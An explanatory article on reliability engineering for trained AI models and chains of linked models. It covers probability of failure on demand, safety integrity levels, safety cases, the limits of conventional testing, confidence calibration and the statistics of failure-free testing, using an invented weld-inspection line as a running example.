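# Assessing the reliability of trained AI models and of chains of linked models

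## Reliability, safety cases and finished models

Reliability assessment means estimating how often a system will fail in use. Engineers developed its methods for machinery and later extended them to hand-written software. Many now have to apply them to AI models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An engineer usually receives such a model after training, often from another company, and may connect its output to a second model. Someone then has to judge how often the whole system will fail and whether it is safe enough to use. Most of the vocabulary for that judgement is older than AI models, and nearly all of it still applies.

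In an invented example, a factory that makes pressure vessels uses three linked models to inspect welds. A camera photographs each weld, and the first model finds defects in the image, such as cracks and pores. The second model grades their severity. The third, a language model (a model that produces text), turns the grades into a written recommendation to repair the weld or leave it alone. Models form a *chain* when the output of one is an input of the next. The defect finder is upstream of the grader, and the language model is downstream of both.

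A *demand* is one occasion on which a system must do its job. In the invented line, a demand is a weld that needs repair. The line fails if it doesn't recommend the repair, whether the first model missed the crack, the second graded it as harmless or the language model left it out of the draft. Recommending repair of a sound weld wastes money, but a sound weld is not a demand, so that error needs a separate count.

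### What reliability covers

*Reliability* is the probability of working without failure for a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes a nearly identical definition from the American National Standards Institute and adapts it to language models by counting future tasks instead of hours. A reliability figure means little without the period or number of uses and the conditions. For the invented line, it might be the probability of missing none of the next 50 welds that need repair, with this camera, lighting and grade of steel.

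Accuracy is a narrower measure, the share of correct answers on one fixed set of data, and it can be very misleading. Suppose 2 in every 100 welds in the invented factory need repair. A line that never recommends a repair is correct for 98% of the welds but fails on every demand.

Safety is yet another property. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes many standards for electrical equipment, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*, university lecture notes). In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that neither reliability nor safety implies the other. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A fail-safe machine, built to enter a safe state when something breaks, can be safe but unreliable. For example, a press that cuts its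 own power at every sensor fault may stop ten times a day.

Leveson's account of the Mars Polar Lander is more relevant to anyone who connects models. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers had expected. The programmers of the onboard software had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, so no component had failed in the engineering sense, and more reliable components would not have prevented the crash.

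Security concerns deliberate attack. If someone doctors the weld photographs, for example, analysing the problem requires a model of the attacker. Reliability can be studied on the assumption that nobody is trying to make the system fail.

### Why a fixed program still needs probabilities

Engineers distinguish random failures, such as a bearing wearing through, from *systematic failures*, which come from the design and happen whenever the same conditions recur. Software failures are systematic. If a program fails on some input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault.

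Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the distinction very misleading for this reason. "Systematic" describes the mechanism that turns a fault into a failure. The user cares about when failures happen, which depends on when a triggering input next turns up, and nobody can predict that. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates two kinds of ignorance. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger failure, or which inputs will come. Say the defect finder in the invented line misses every hairline crack photographed under glare. An engineer who discovered this would still not know whether the next bad weld will be one of those cracks. If an engineer instead had next month's photographs but had not yet run the model on them, they would still not know which ones it will get wrong. Either kind of ignorance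 is enough to make the failures a matter of probability.

The same reasoning applies to trained models. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, treats the failures of an AI component as systematic in principle. In practice, the report continues, it is so hard to describe the inputs that lead to failure that engineers do better to treat the failures as random. (That difficulty is also a large part of why the usual methods struggle with such models.)

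A spare bearing protects against wear, but a spare copy of a program doesn't protect against a systematic fault, because it fails on the same input as the first. When several components fail together because of a shared cause, the failures are called *common-cause failures*. Components that run different code can also fail this way. If the defect finder and the grader in the invented line were both trained on photographs taken in good light, glare may cause both to fail on the same weld.

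### Probability of failure on demand

For a system that acts on separate demands, the basic measure is the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the system fails on the next demand. Calculating it requires two more things.

The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system will meet in use. The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a given output was a failure. For a fixed program that always gives the same output for the same input, Zhao writes the PFD as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

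PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over every possible demand x. P(x) is the probability of that demand under the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the oracle judges the output a failure and 0 otherwise. The PFD is therefore the total probability of the demands on which the system fails.

If hairline cracks under glare make up 2% of the welds that need repair, and the invented line handles everything else correctly, its PFD is 0.02. Moving the same three models to a hall with skylights, where such cracks make up 10%, raises the PFD to 0.10 without changing any of the models' parameters. Littlewood points out more generally that people speak loosely of the reliability of a software product when they mean its reliability in a particular environment.

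It also follows that counting faults is a poor guide to reliability. Littlewood and Zhao cite a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

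Reliability is the probability of getting through a series of demands without failure. If the demands are independent and the PFD stays constant, the reliability over n demands is (1 − PFD)ⁿ. At a PFD of 0.02, the invented line has a 98% chance of catching any one bad weld, but only about a 36% chance of catching all of 50 bad welds.

The formula assumes that the same input always gives the same result. But language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same graded defects can lead to a good draft in one run and a bad one in the next. F(x) then becomes a probability between 0 and 1. The formula also assumes that the oracle is always right. If human inspectors act as the oracle for the invented line and overlook the same faint cracks as the defect finder, the test record will list those failures as successes.

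How low should a PFD be? The most common yardstick is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Lundteigen gives these ranges for functions that face, on average, less than one demand a year, which the standard calls low-demand mode:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Fails fewer than |
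|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 time in 100 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 time in 10 |

For comparison, according to Littlewood, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to meet a PFD of 0.001, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

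A busy weld line does not qualify as low-demand. From one demand a year upwards, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than 0.00001. If the invented line, with its PFD of 0.02, meets one bad weld an hour, it produces 0.02 dangerous failures an hour. That is 2,000 times the SIL 1 limit, even though a PFD of 0.02 falls within the SIL 1 band for low-demand systems.

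A system needs more than a low probability of failure to qualify for a SIL. Lundteigen explains that a SIL also determines how much effort the standard requires in hardware design, software development, procedures and tools, partly because engineers cannot always include some kinds of failure, such as systematic faults, in the calculated probabilities. A team that measures a PFD of 0.005 for its model has therefore met only one of the requirements for SIL 2.

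### Finished models and base models

A trained model is essentially a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the defect finder in the invented line, developers would collect photographs on which inspectors had marked the defects. A training algorithm runs a photograph through the model, compares the output with the inspectors' marks, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to those marks, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Because nobody writes down what a crack looks like, Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, says that the training data express part of the requirements. The developers then test the model on separate data, since testing it on the training photographs would, in Dstl's comparison, be like giving a student the exam paper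 together with the answers.

The developers can freeze the weights when training ends, but everything around them can still change, including the camera, the software that crops the photographs and the written instructions given to the language model. Zhao counts the weights, instructions and similar settings as part of what an assessor has assessed.

People call many such models "pretrained", a word with two meanings. In Adelard's report for the nuclear regulator, a pre-trained system is one that learns once, before deployment, and does not develop during operation. The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, calls this a "locked model" in its AI glossary, in contrast to models that continue learning. AI developers more often use "pretrained" for a model that has already been trained on a large body of general data and that others can adapt to their own task with further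 training. The FDA glossary describes these under the name "foundation models". Cost is one reason to adapt an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, far more than a weld shop would spend.

Separate names remove the confusion. A *finished model* is a trained model whose weights no longer change while it is in use. A *base model* is a general model, usually trained by another organisation, that is adapted to a particular task. A base model can become a finished model. The language model in the invented line, for example, began as another company's base model. The factory adapted it with a few thousand old repair reports and then froze it, and it has been a finished model since. The defect finder and the grader are finished models too.

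A model that keeps learning in use is not finished, and it is hard to assess. New data keep changing its weights, so it may respond differently to the same photograph next month. Continued learning can be useful where conditions change slowly. But an assessor would have to show that every change it could make to the model is safe, which the consultancy Adelard considers likely to be infeasible in most cases. Adelard's report mostly assumes models that have stopped learning.

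### What goes into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations, among others, have since adopted them.

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a notation that splits a case into these three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as that the invented line misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the welds in hall 3 that need repair. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, perhaps that the engineers tested the line on a representative sample of hall 3's bad welds and checked every result by X-ray. The evidence is the test report and the X-ray records.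 Together with claims about other safeguards, this claim would support a larger one about the safety of the finished vessels. One such safeguard is a *monitor*, a separate component that checks a model's input or output and can block it or bring the system to a safe state. In the invented line, a monitor could reject photographs with glare and hold those welds for a human inspector.

A good case also includes evidence against the system. Dstl advises assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and suspects that anyone who finds no negative evidence has not looked hard enough.

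Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development until its retirement. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that passing the final tests is only one part of the safety argument. This is a problem for the buyer of a finished model, because most of the decisions that shaped it were made before the buyer was involved, often at another company.

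They also object to a theoretical safety case outline that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute drew up for advanced AI. The outline bases its claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Adelard's notation allows this only where the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. Omitting the argument is hard to defend for a trained model, because the step from test results to a claim about future behaviour is what is in dispute.

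## Why conventional reliability methods fall short on AI output

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone to show that equipment or software is dependable. They also use failure records for the parts, documents that link each requirement to the design, evidence of a careful development process, and analyses of what could go wrong. Most of these methods require someone to know how the system produces its output. Nobody knows this about a trained model in enough detail, and the consequences differ from method to method.

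### Failure rates of parts

Engineers can often predict the reliability of hardware before they build it. Manufacturers and users record how often each type of relay, valve or sensor breaks. If a system needs all its parts to work, the engineer adds up their failure rates. If the lamp in the invented weld line fails 20 times per million hours and the camera 5 times, the line will lose its picture about 25 times per million hours. The method assumes that new parts will behave like the recorded ones, and that the system fails because a part has failed.

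Conventional reliability analysis works for the lamp, the camera and the computer that runs the models, but not for the models themselves. Weights don't wear out, and nobody keeps failure records for them. Adelard notes that many techniques for handling random failures trace a system failure back to a failed component, whereas it is often meaningless to attribute a model's wrong output to particular weights. Ordinary software has no failure rates for its parts either, but its engineers make up for this with detailed knowledge of the design.

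### Requirements and the development process

Developers of critical software write down its requirements, turn them into a specification and then into code, and check each step against the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe three checks. The specification must meet the requirements, the code must meet the specification, and any code that serves no requirement must do no harm. The last check matters when, for example, developers install a whole software library to use two of its functions.

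The first problem with a trained model is its specification. Adelard argues that people use AI mostly where nobody can write a complete one. If someone could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably program the function conventionally. So the written requirement stays general ("find the cracks") and the training data supply the detail, which may not be what anyone intended. For example, Adelard describes a medical model that learns to recognise the hospital's name on the image because most of the positive cases came from that hospital. A reviewer could find such a mistake by reading ordinary code, but not by reading a model's weights.

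Checking for surplus content is even harder. The language model in the invented line still contains whatever its base model learned about tax law and cooking. The requirements included none of this knowledge, and nobody can show that it never affects a repair recommendation.

Regulators also give credit for how developers worked. Britain's nuclear industry expects an independent assessment of the finished system and evidence of good practice at every stage of development, on the reasoning that each stage catches mistakes made in earlier ones. Adelard argues that good practice for AI has not settled because development is experimental and changes so fast. Even if it did settle, Adelard argues, following it would earn limited credit, because developers cannot trace how training turns their intentions into behaviour and so cannot catch the earlier mistakes. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence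 in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), also finds no agreed good practice for AI in safety systems.

Some conventional reliability methods are still useful for AI. Strict version control applies to models and training data as much as to code. Tools that analyse code without running it can prove that the program carrying out the model's arithmetic will not crash, but they cannot prove that the model finds cracks.

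### Boundary values and code coverage

Testers of ordinary software cannot try every input, so they concentrate on values near the points where the program's behaviour should change. Suppose a conventional program in the invented factory rejects any weld with a crack longer than 3 mm. A tester would try 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 mm. If all three give the right result, the tester has little reason to try 1 mm or 10 mm, because the code makes a single comparison and treats all values on the same side of the limit alike.

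Adelard identifies two assumptions here: that testers can find the boundaries, and that behaviour between them is predictable. Neither assumption is safe for a model that processes photographs. The boundary between "crack" and "no crack" depends on combinations of millions of pixel values, and nobody can map it. Researchers have also seen AI models fail far from any expected boundary. The defect finder in the invented line might detect a 2 mm crack and a 4 mm crack but miss a similar 3 mm one.

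Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains that tests are more likely to expose a problem in the code when they cover more statements. This does not hold for neural networks, the layered calculations behind most current AI models. A typical network does the same arithmetic on every photograph, so testing it on one photograph can run nearly all of the code but reveal very little about how it handles others.

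Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network. The simplest measure, which dates from 2017, is the share of neurons (small units of the calculation) whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models. The measures detected variety fairly well. Coverage rose with the spread of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the range of categories in 30. But the measures were poor at detecting errors, since inputs that made the models fail added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests produced only 3.35% or 4.56% more error-causing inputs (the paper gives both figures). A supplier who reports high neuron coverage has probably used varied tests, but those tests may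 still have missed most of the errors.

### Finding and removing faults

Developers of ordinary software test it, fix the faults they find and test again. *Reliability growth models* use the record of failures during this work to predict how reliable the program will become. In the simplest kind, a program starts with N faults, each adding the same amount φ to its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and each repair removes one fault for good. After i repairs,

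PFD = φ × (N − i)

With 10 faults that each contribute 0.002, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) starts at 0.02 and falls to 0.008 after six repairs. More realistic models allow for faults that contribute unequally and for botched repairs, but they still assume that the repaired program is largely the same as before.

Retraining undermines that assumption. If the defect finder in the invented line misses cracks under glare, the developers have no faulty code to correct, so they add photographs with glare and train the model again. This changes weights that the model uses for every photograph, so it may find the cracks under glare but miss pores that it used to find. Adelard considers new errors likely after such a change, and says that almost any change to the training process calls for complete revalidation. Even the order of the training data can significantly alter the result.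 A growth curve drawn through successive retrained models would combine measurements of different systems.

Repair can still be worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop, developed with commercial aircraft in mind, in which finding and fixing faults in service considerably improves long-run safety even when some repairs are imperfect. For AI models, the benefit depends on whether retraining repairs more than it breaks, which only fresh tests can establish. There may also be too many faults to remove one by one. A later position paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), attributes the limited success of training language models not to give harmful or useless answers to "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

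Fault-finding tests are also a poor measure of reliability, even for ordinary software, because testers looking for faults choose difficult cases. If the invented defect finder misses 30 of 100 cracks that an engineer deliberately photographed under glare, the engineer has learned something about glare but cannot conclude that the PFD is 0.3. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to the hardest manoeuvres, and reliability testing to the driving test. Public AI benchmarks are mostly closer to the lessons, because their tasks are selected and often difficult.

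### Failure modes and fault trees

In *failure-mode analysis*, engineers list how each component can fail and work out the effects. A *fault tree* starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. If engineers know the probabilities of the basic events, they can calculate the probability of the accident. Both methods depend on a reasonably complete list of possible failures. Adelard doubts that analysts can produce one for AI components, because these can fail in new and surprising ways, especially on inputs that were rare in the training data.

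The methods can be adapted, as Chambers (2025) did in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* for a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Chambers works in the science division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the paper does not represent the regulator's policy. Analysts using the adapted methods work through prompts such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", much as they would consider a late or missing signal in the older versions. Chambers found that the vehicle might mistake a shiny floor for open space.

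The numbers are less convincing. The failure-mode table gives the vision system's misreading of its surroundings 9 for severity, 5 for how often it occurs and 7 for how hard it is to detect, which multiply to a risk score of 315. An engineer could base the 5 on failure records if the component were a relay, but for a model that meets unfamiliar lighting it has to be a judgement. The fault tree includes events such as "algorithmic blind spots", and it is hard to see how anyone would put a probability on those.

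Chambers also calculates the collision risk for a system with four layers of protection. A navigation error that would lead to a collision occurs 0.1 times a year, and the layers have PFDs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying these numbers gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But the first layer is itself an AI safeguard, and Chambers warns that it may fail together with the main model if both learned from similar data. If it always did, the rate would rise to one collision in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. Chambers concludes that engineers cannot assume such layers are independent, and calls the adapted methods only an initial step.

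### What Adelard concludes, and why understanding matters

Adelard argues to the nuclear regulator that AI components lack a specification, behave unpredictably between test points and can suffer side effects from retraining. It concludes from these problems together that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

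The report concludes in one place that it is infeasible for an AI component to *achieve* the same reliability, and in another that nobody can at present *show* that it does. The argument supports only the second claim, since a model that nobody can analyse might still fail very rarely. Adelard does not rule out AI in nuclear work. AI could be justified where it reduces other risks by more than it adds, and where the rest of the system can tolerate or catch its failures.

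Bloomfield and Rushby explain that understanding a system matters so much when the required reliability is high because testing alone would take too long. The critical systems of a commercial aircraft are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about 115,000 years of testing with one system, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Regulators certify aircraft anyway because engineers have examined the design closely enough to be confident, before the tests begin, that it contains few or no faults.

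That prior confidence lets assessors conclude more from the same amount of testing. If they know nothing about a system and see it run for n hours without failure, Bloomfield and Rushby give it only about an even chance of surviving another n hours. If they were already 95% confident that it had no faults, the same test would let them expect about 10n more hours without failure. Assessors of a trained model have no good grounds for such confidence, so they must rely on the tests alone.

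Researchers have begun to link groups of neurons in trained models to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this some way short of the understanding they require. They accept that statistically valid testing could be enough where only modest confidence is needed, but they do not think the usual ways of testing and benchmarking AI are statistically valid.

### Zhao's ten considerations

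Zhao starts from the simpler observation that a language model is still software. Assessors still need to know how likely it is to do what its users require during future use, and the concepts of PFD, operational profile and oracle still apply, but the modelling becomes much harder. Zhao lists ten things that an assessor must settle and compares several kinds of system, including safety software built to the standard IEC 61508 and a service based on a language model.

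| What to settle | Safety software | Language model service |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | PFD, or the chance of surviving the next N demands | Failure probability or average severity per task, or failures per response or hour |
| Unit of use | One demand | One task, perhaps a whole conversation, or total time in service |
| Failure | The specified safety function does not work | False statement, unsafe answer, privacy leak or unfinished task, often a matter of degree |
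| Oracle | Specification, logs and plant data | Fixed rules, or people or models acting as judges, who may disagree or be biased |
| Random process | Usually a series of yes-or-no results | May need graded results and a model of what happened earlier |
| Dependence | Tests can be independent if the system resets each time | Shared users, documents and conversation history link the results |
| Operational profile | Demands expected at one plant | A changing mix of users, purposes, languages and histories |
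| Variation within a task | Requirements state the tolerances | Rewording or reformatting a request may change the result |
| Estimate and uncertainty | Established methods for rare failures | Must also allow for errors by the judges, linked results and changes over time |
| Lifetime of the claim | Tied to one version, its hardware and the plant | Changes to the model, instructions, document search or filters can end it |

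Variation within a task has no close equivalent in most older software. A calculator's programmers can guarantee that extra spaces in a sum will not change the result. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points when only the format of the instructions changed. This result does not show how often users would meet a bad format, but it does mean that an assessor cannot judge a model's reliability on a task by testing only one wording.

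The oracle can also be less dependable than it looks. Zhao cites another study, by Zhou and colleagues, in which language models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often than others but declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. Human judges overlooked some of these, particularly on difficult questions. A larger test with the same judges would not correct the judges' mistakes.

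Not every application has all ten problems in full. In the invented weld line, each demand is a single weld, and the factory controls the format of the language model's instructions and can clear the model's memory between welds. An X-ray can usually confirm whether a weld had a crack. By comparison, a chatbot that gives the public welding advice would be very hard to assess.

### How far the two positions conflict

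Zhao and Adelard disagree less than they seem to. Adelard treats the failures of an AI component as random for practical purposes and compares its PFD with that of conventional software, which makes sense only if the PFD of an AI component is meaningful. Zhao's proposed framework has yet to be tested as a whole, and Zhao allows that an assessment may correctly conclude that the evidence does not support the claim.

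They also consider very different levels of reliability. Zhao's worked example is a hypothetical customer-support service that must keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit of the uncertainty is 2.9%, so the service does not pass. Bloomfield and Rushby's main examples are aircraft and cars, for which they want failure rates many orders of magnitude lower. A method that can measure a failure probability of 2% may be unable to demonstrate a probability of one in a billion.

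Adelard's objections are also somewhat weaker when the aim is to measure a failure probability instead of proving that faults are absent. The missing specification matters less, for example, because measurement requires only a dependable oracle, which is much easier to provide. Nobody can specify what a crack looks like in every possible photograph, but an inspector with an X-ray can still decide afterwards whether the invented line missed one. Even an oracle may be difficult to provide for the language model's written recommendations if two competent engineers would disagree about the right repair.

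Boundary-value testing requires assumptions about how the model behaves between test points, but random sampling does not. If testers draw welds at random from those that will occur in the factory, the share of misses estimates the PFD without any assumptions about the untested welds, just as a poll can estimate a vote without asking every voter. Drawing such a sample is itself difficult. Retraining undermines both kinds of evidence because the test results came from the old model.

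There is still a limit on the level of reliability that anyone can demonstrate. Adelard states this limit too broadly when it says that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability typically required of any safety or safety-related system. The IET guidance makes a similar statement about the whole range of integrity levels, which starts at a PFD of just under 0.1. A factory with good records could check enough welds to support a claim at that level, but a claim around 0.00001, at the other end of the range, would require both testing and an understanding of the design that nobody has for a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby's position, that testing can support modest claims but not strong ones, fits the arguments best.

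### Confidence scores

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, such as "crack, 97%". A 97% score does not necessarily mean a 3% chance of failure, so the model's reliability still has to be measured.

A model's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that about 97% of the outputs scored at 97% are correct. Even perfectly calibrated scores do not give a PFD. In the invented factory, a line that never recommends a repair is right for 98% of welds. If it stated 98% confidence each time, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but its PFD would be 1 because it would miss every weld that needs repair.

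Adelard explains that a model often learns its confidence scores in the same way as its other outputs. Adelard sees little evidence that these scores match the probability of being right, and advises against relying on them in operation. Language models can also state their confidence in words. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes such a statement as just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right.

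Some recent results support this scepticism. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models trained to follow instructions report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Uncertainty calculated from the probabilities the models assign to possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

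*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a signal inside the model that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. Making the two match by adjusting the model's internal activity improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which users of hosted commercial models usually don't have.

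ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, give a more favourable picture of the strongest models. They put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models released in 2025 and early 2026 and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. The subjects included spatial puzzles, arithmetic and facts that the models could not have known. The researchers used the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875.

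Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and one minute per question. Some models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed right considerably more often.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score could just mean that a model got most answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly, and if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score is clearly better, so its stated confidence helps to identify the wrong answers.

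Adelard's remark about the lack of evidence is therefore too sweeping for the best language models, at least on multiple-choice questions, but it is still sound advice for a buyer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, had the worst score, 0.367, so a buyer cannot rely on the maker's name or a recent release date. The scores can also become less accurate when the inputs change, for instance when a factory installs new lamps.

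Engineers can correct a model's scores by comparing them with known results and rescaling them. For the invented line, they would need a set of welds from the same hall whose true condition inspectors had established by X-ray. If the set included enough welds that needed repair, the factory could estimate the PFD without the scores by counting how many of those welds the line had missed. The scores could still help a monitor decide which welds to send to a human inspector, but the factory would have to measure how many of the line's misses this caught.

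## What failure-free testing can prove about a finished model

An engineer can measure a model's probability of failure on demand (PFD) directly by counting its misses on welds of known condition, provided that every test examines the same model. If the weights changed during testing, the count would describe a mixture of models, some of them no longer in use. Freezing the weights makes the tests repeated samples of one fixed model, so ordinary statistics applies to them. The camera settings, the cropping software and the language model's instructions also have to stay the same during the test.

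### Looking for faults or measuring reliability

Tests drawn at random from real use can show how often failures would occur in use, even though most of the tests will be easy. A good engineer could devise harder tests that find faults, but those wouldn't show how often the faults matter. The difference is important because many of the faults in Adams's IBM data would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. IBM could observe such faults because it had so many machines in use. On 5,000 machines, a fault of this kind appears about once a year. Few other collections of fault reports record how much people used the software, according to Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. IBM had the figures because it charged customers by machine usage.

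*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent faults appeared early, so the later repairs fixed rarer and rarer ones.

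### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that the invented weld line has a PFD of p, and that the result on one bad weld has no influence on the next. Its chance of getting through n demands without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the PFD is below p, the testers choose n so large that a line with a PFD of p would rarely get through:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

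n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the required sample size is roughly 3/p. The table gives the exact sizes, along with those needed if the testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure. Allowing one failure adds the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side of the first inequality.

| PFD to be shown, at 95% confidence | Demands with no failure | Demands with one failure | Welds to inspect for the failure-free test |
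|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 59,800 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 599,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 5,991,200 |

The last column assumes that the invented factory has improved its welding, so that only one weld in 200 needs repair. Finding 2,995 bad welds then means inspecting about 599,000 welds, which takes around 20 months at 1,000 a day. Better welding makes the inspection line harder to test, since about 150,000 welds would have been enough when 2 in 100 needed repair. The factory also has to X-ray welds that the line passed as sound, because any bad welds it missed are among them. The factory could make bad welds on purpose, but those might not resemble the ones that occur in production.

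A 95% confidence level means that a line with a PFD of 0.001 or worse would pass the 2,995-demand test at most 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% probable that the line which passed is good enough.

Good systems can also easily fail the test. A line with a PFD of 0.0005, twice as good as required, has only about a 22% chance of handling 2,995 demands without a miss. A line needs a PFD of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

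The factory has to choose the number of tolerated misses before it starts testing. Suppose the line misses one weld in the planned 2,995, and the factory then decides to continue to 4,742 and accept a single miss. The line has now had two chances to pass. A line with a PFD of exactly 0.001 would pass on one of them about 7.6% of the time, so the factory can no longer claim 95% confidence.

### The limits that researchers found in 1993

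Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. (Bloomfield and Rushby's figure for aircraft, about 115,000 years, is ten times smaller because their requirement is one failure in a billion hours.) One observed failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

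Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a day in service and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 1.3 years. With one input a month, it takes 16 days. They doubted this would help much, because slower systems usually need longer for each input and somebody still has to check every answer.

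Image models come closer to the exception than flight controls do. The hypothetical defect finder could check photographs of 29,956 bad welds in less than an hour, at a tenth of a second each. But the factory would need more than 16 years to collect those photographs if it made 1,000 welds a day and one in 200 was bad.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. They used *Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor writes down how probable each possible failure rate seems before the test (the *prior*) and then updates those probabilities with the results. An assessor with no idea of the rate might use a uniform prior, which favours no value over another. For a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini then obtain a probability of

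t₀ / (t₀ + t)

that it will survive another t hours. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. This is the origin of the even odds that Bloomfield and Rushby quote.

The version for separate demands is easy to derive. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, the probability of n successes in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1/(n + 1). The average probability of n + m successes is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability of m further successes after n have already happened:

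(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 2,995 demands without a failure, the invented line has a 98.4% chance of handling all of the next 50 correctly, but only about a 50% chance of handling all of the next 2,995 correctly.

A more favourable prior improves the odds, but the assessor then has to justify that prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million. In one of their calculations, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

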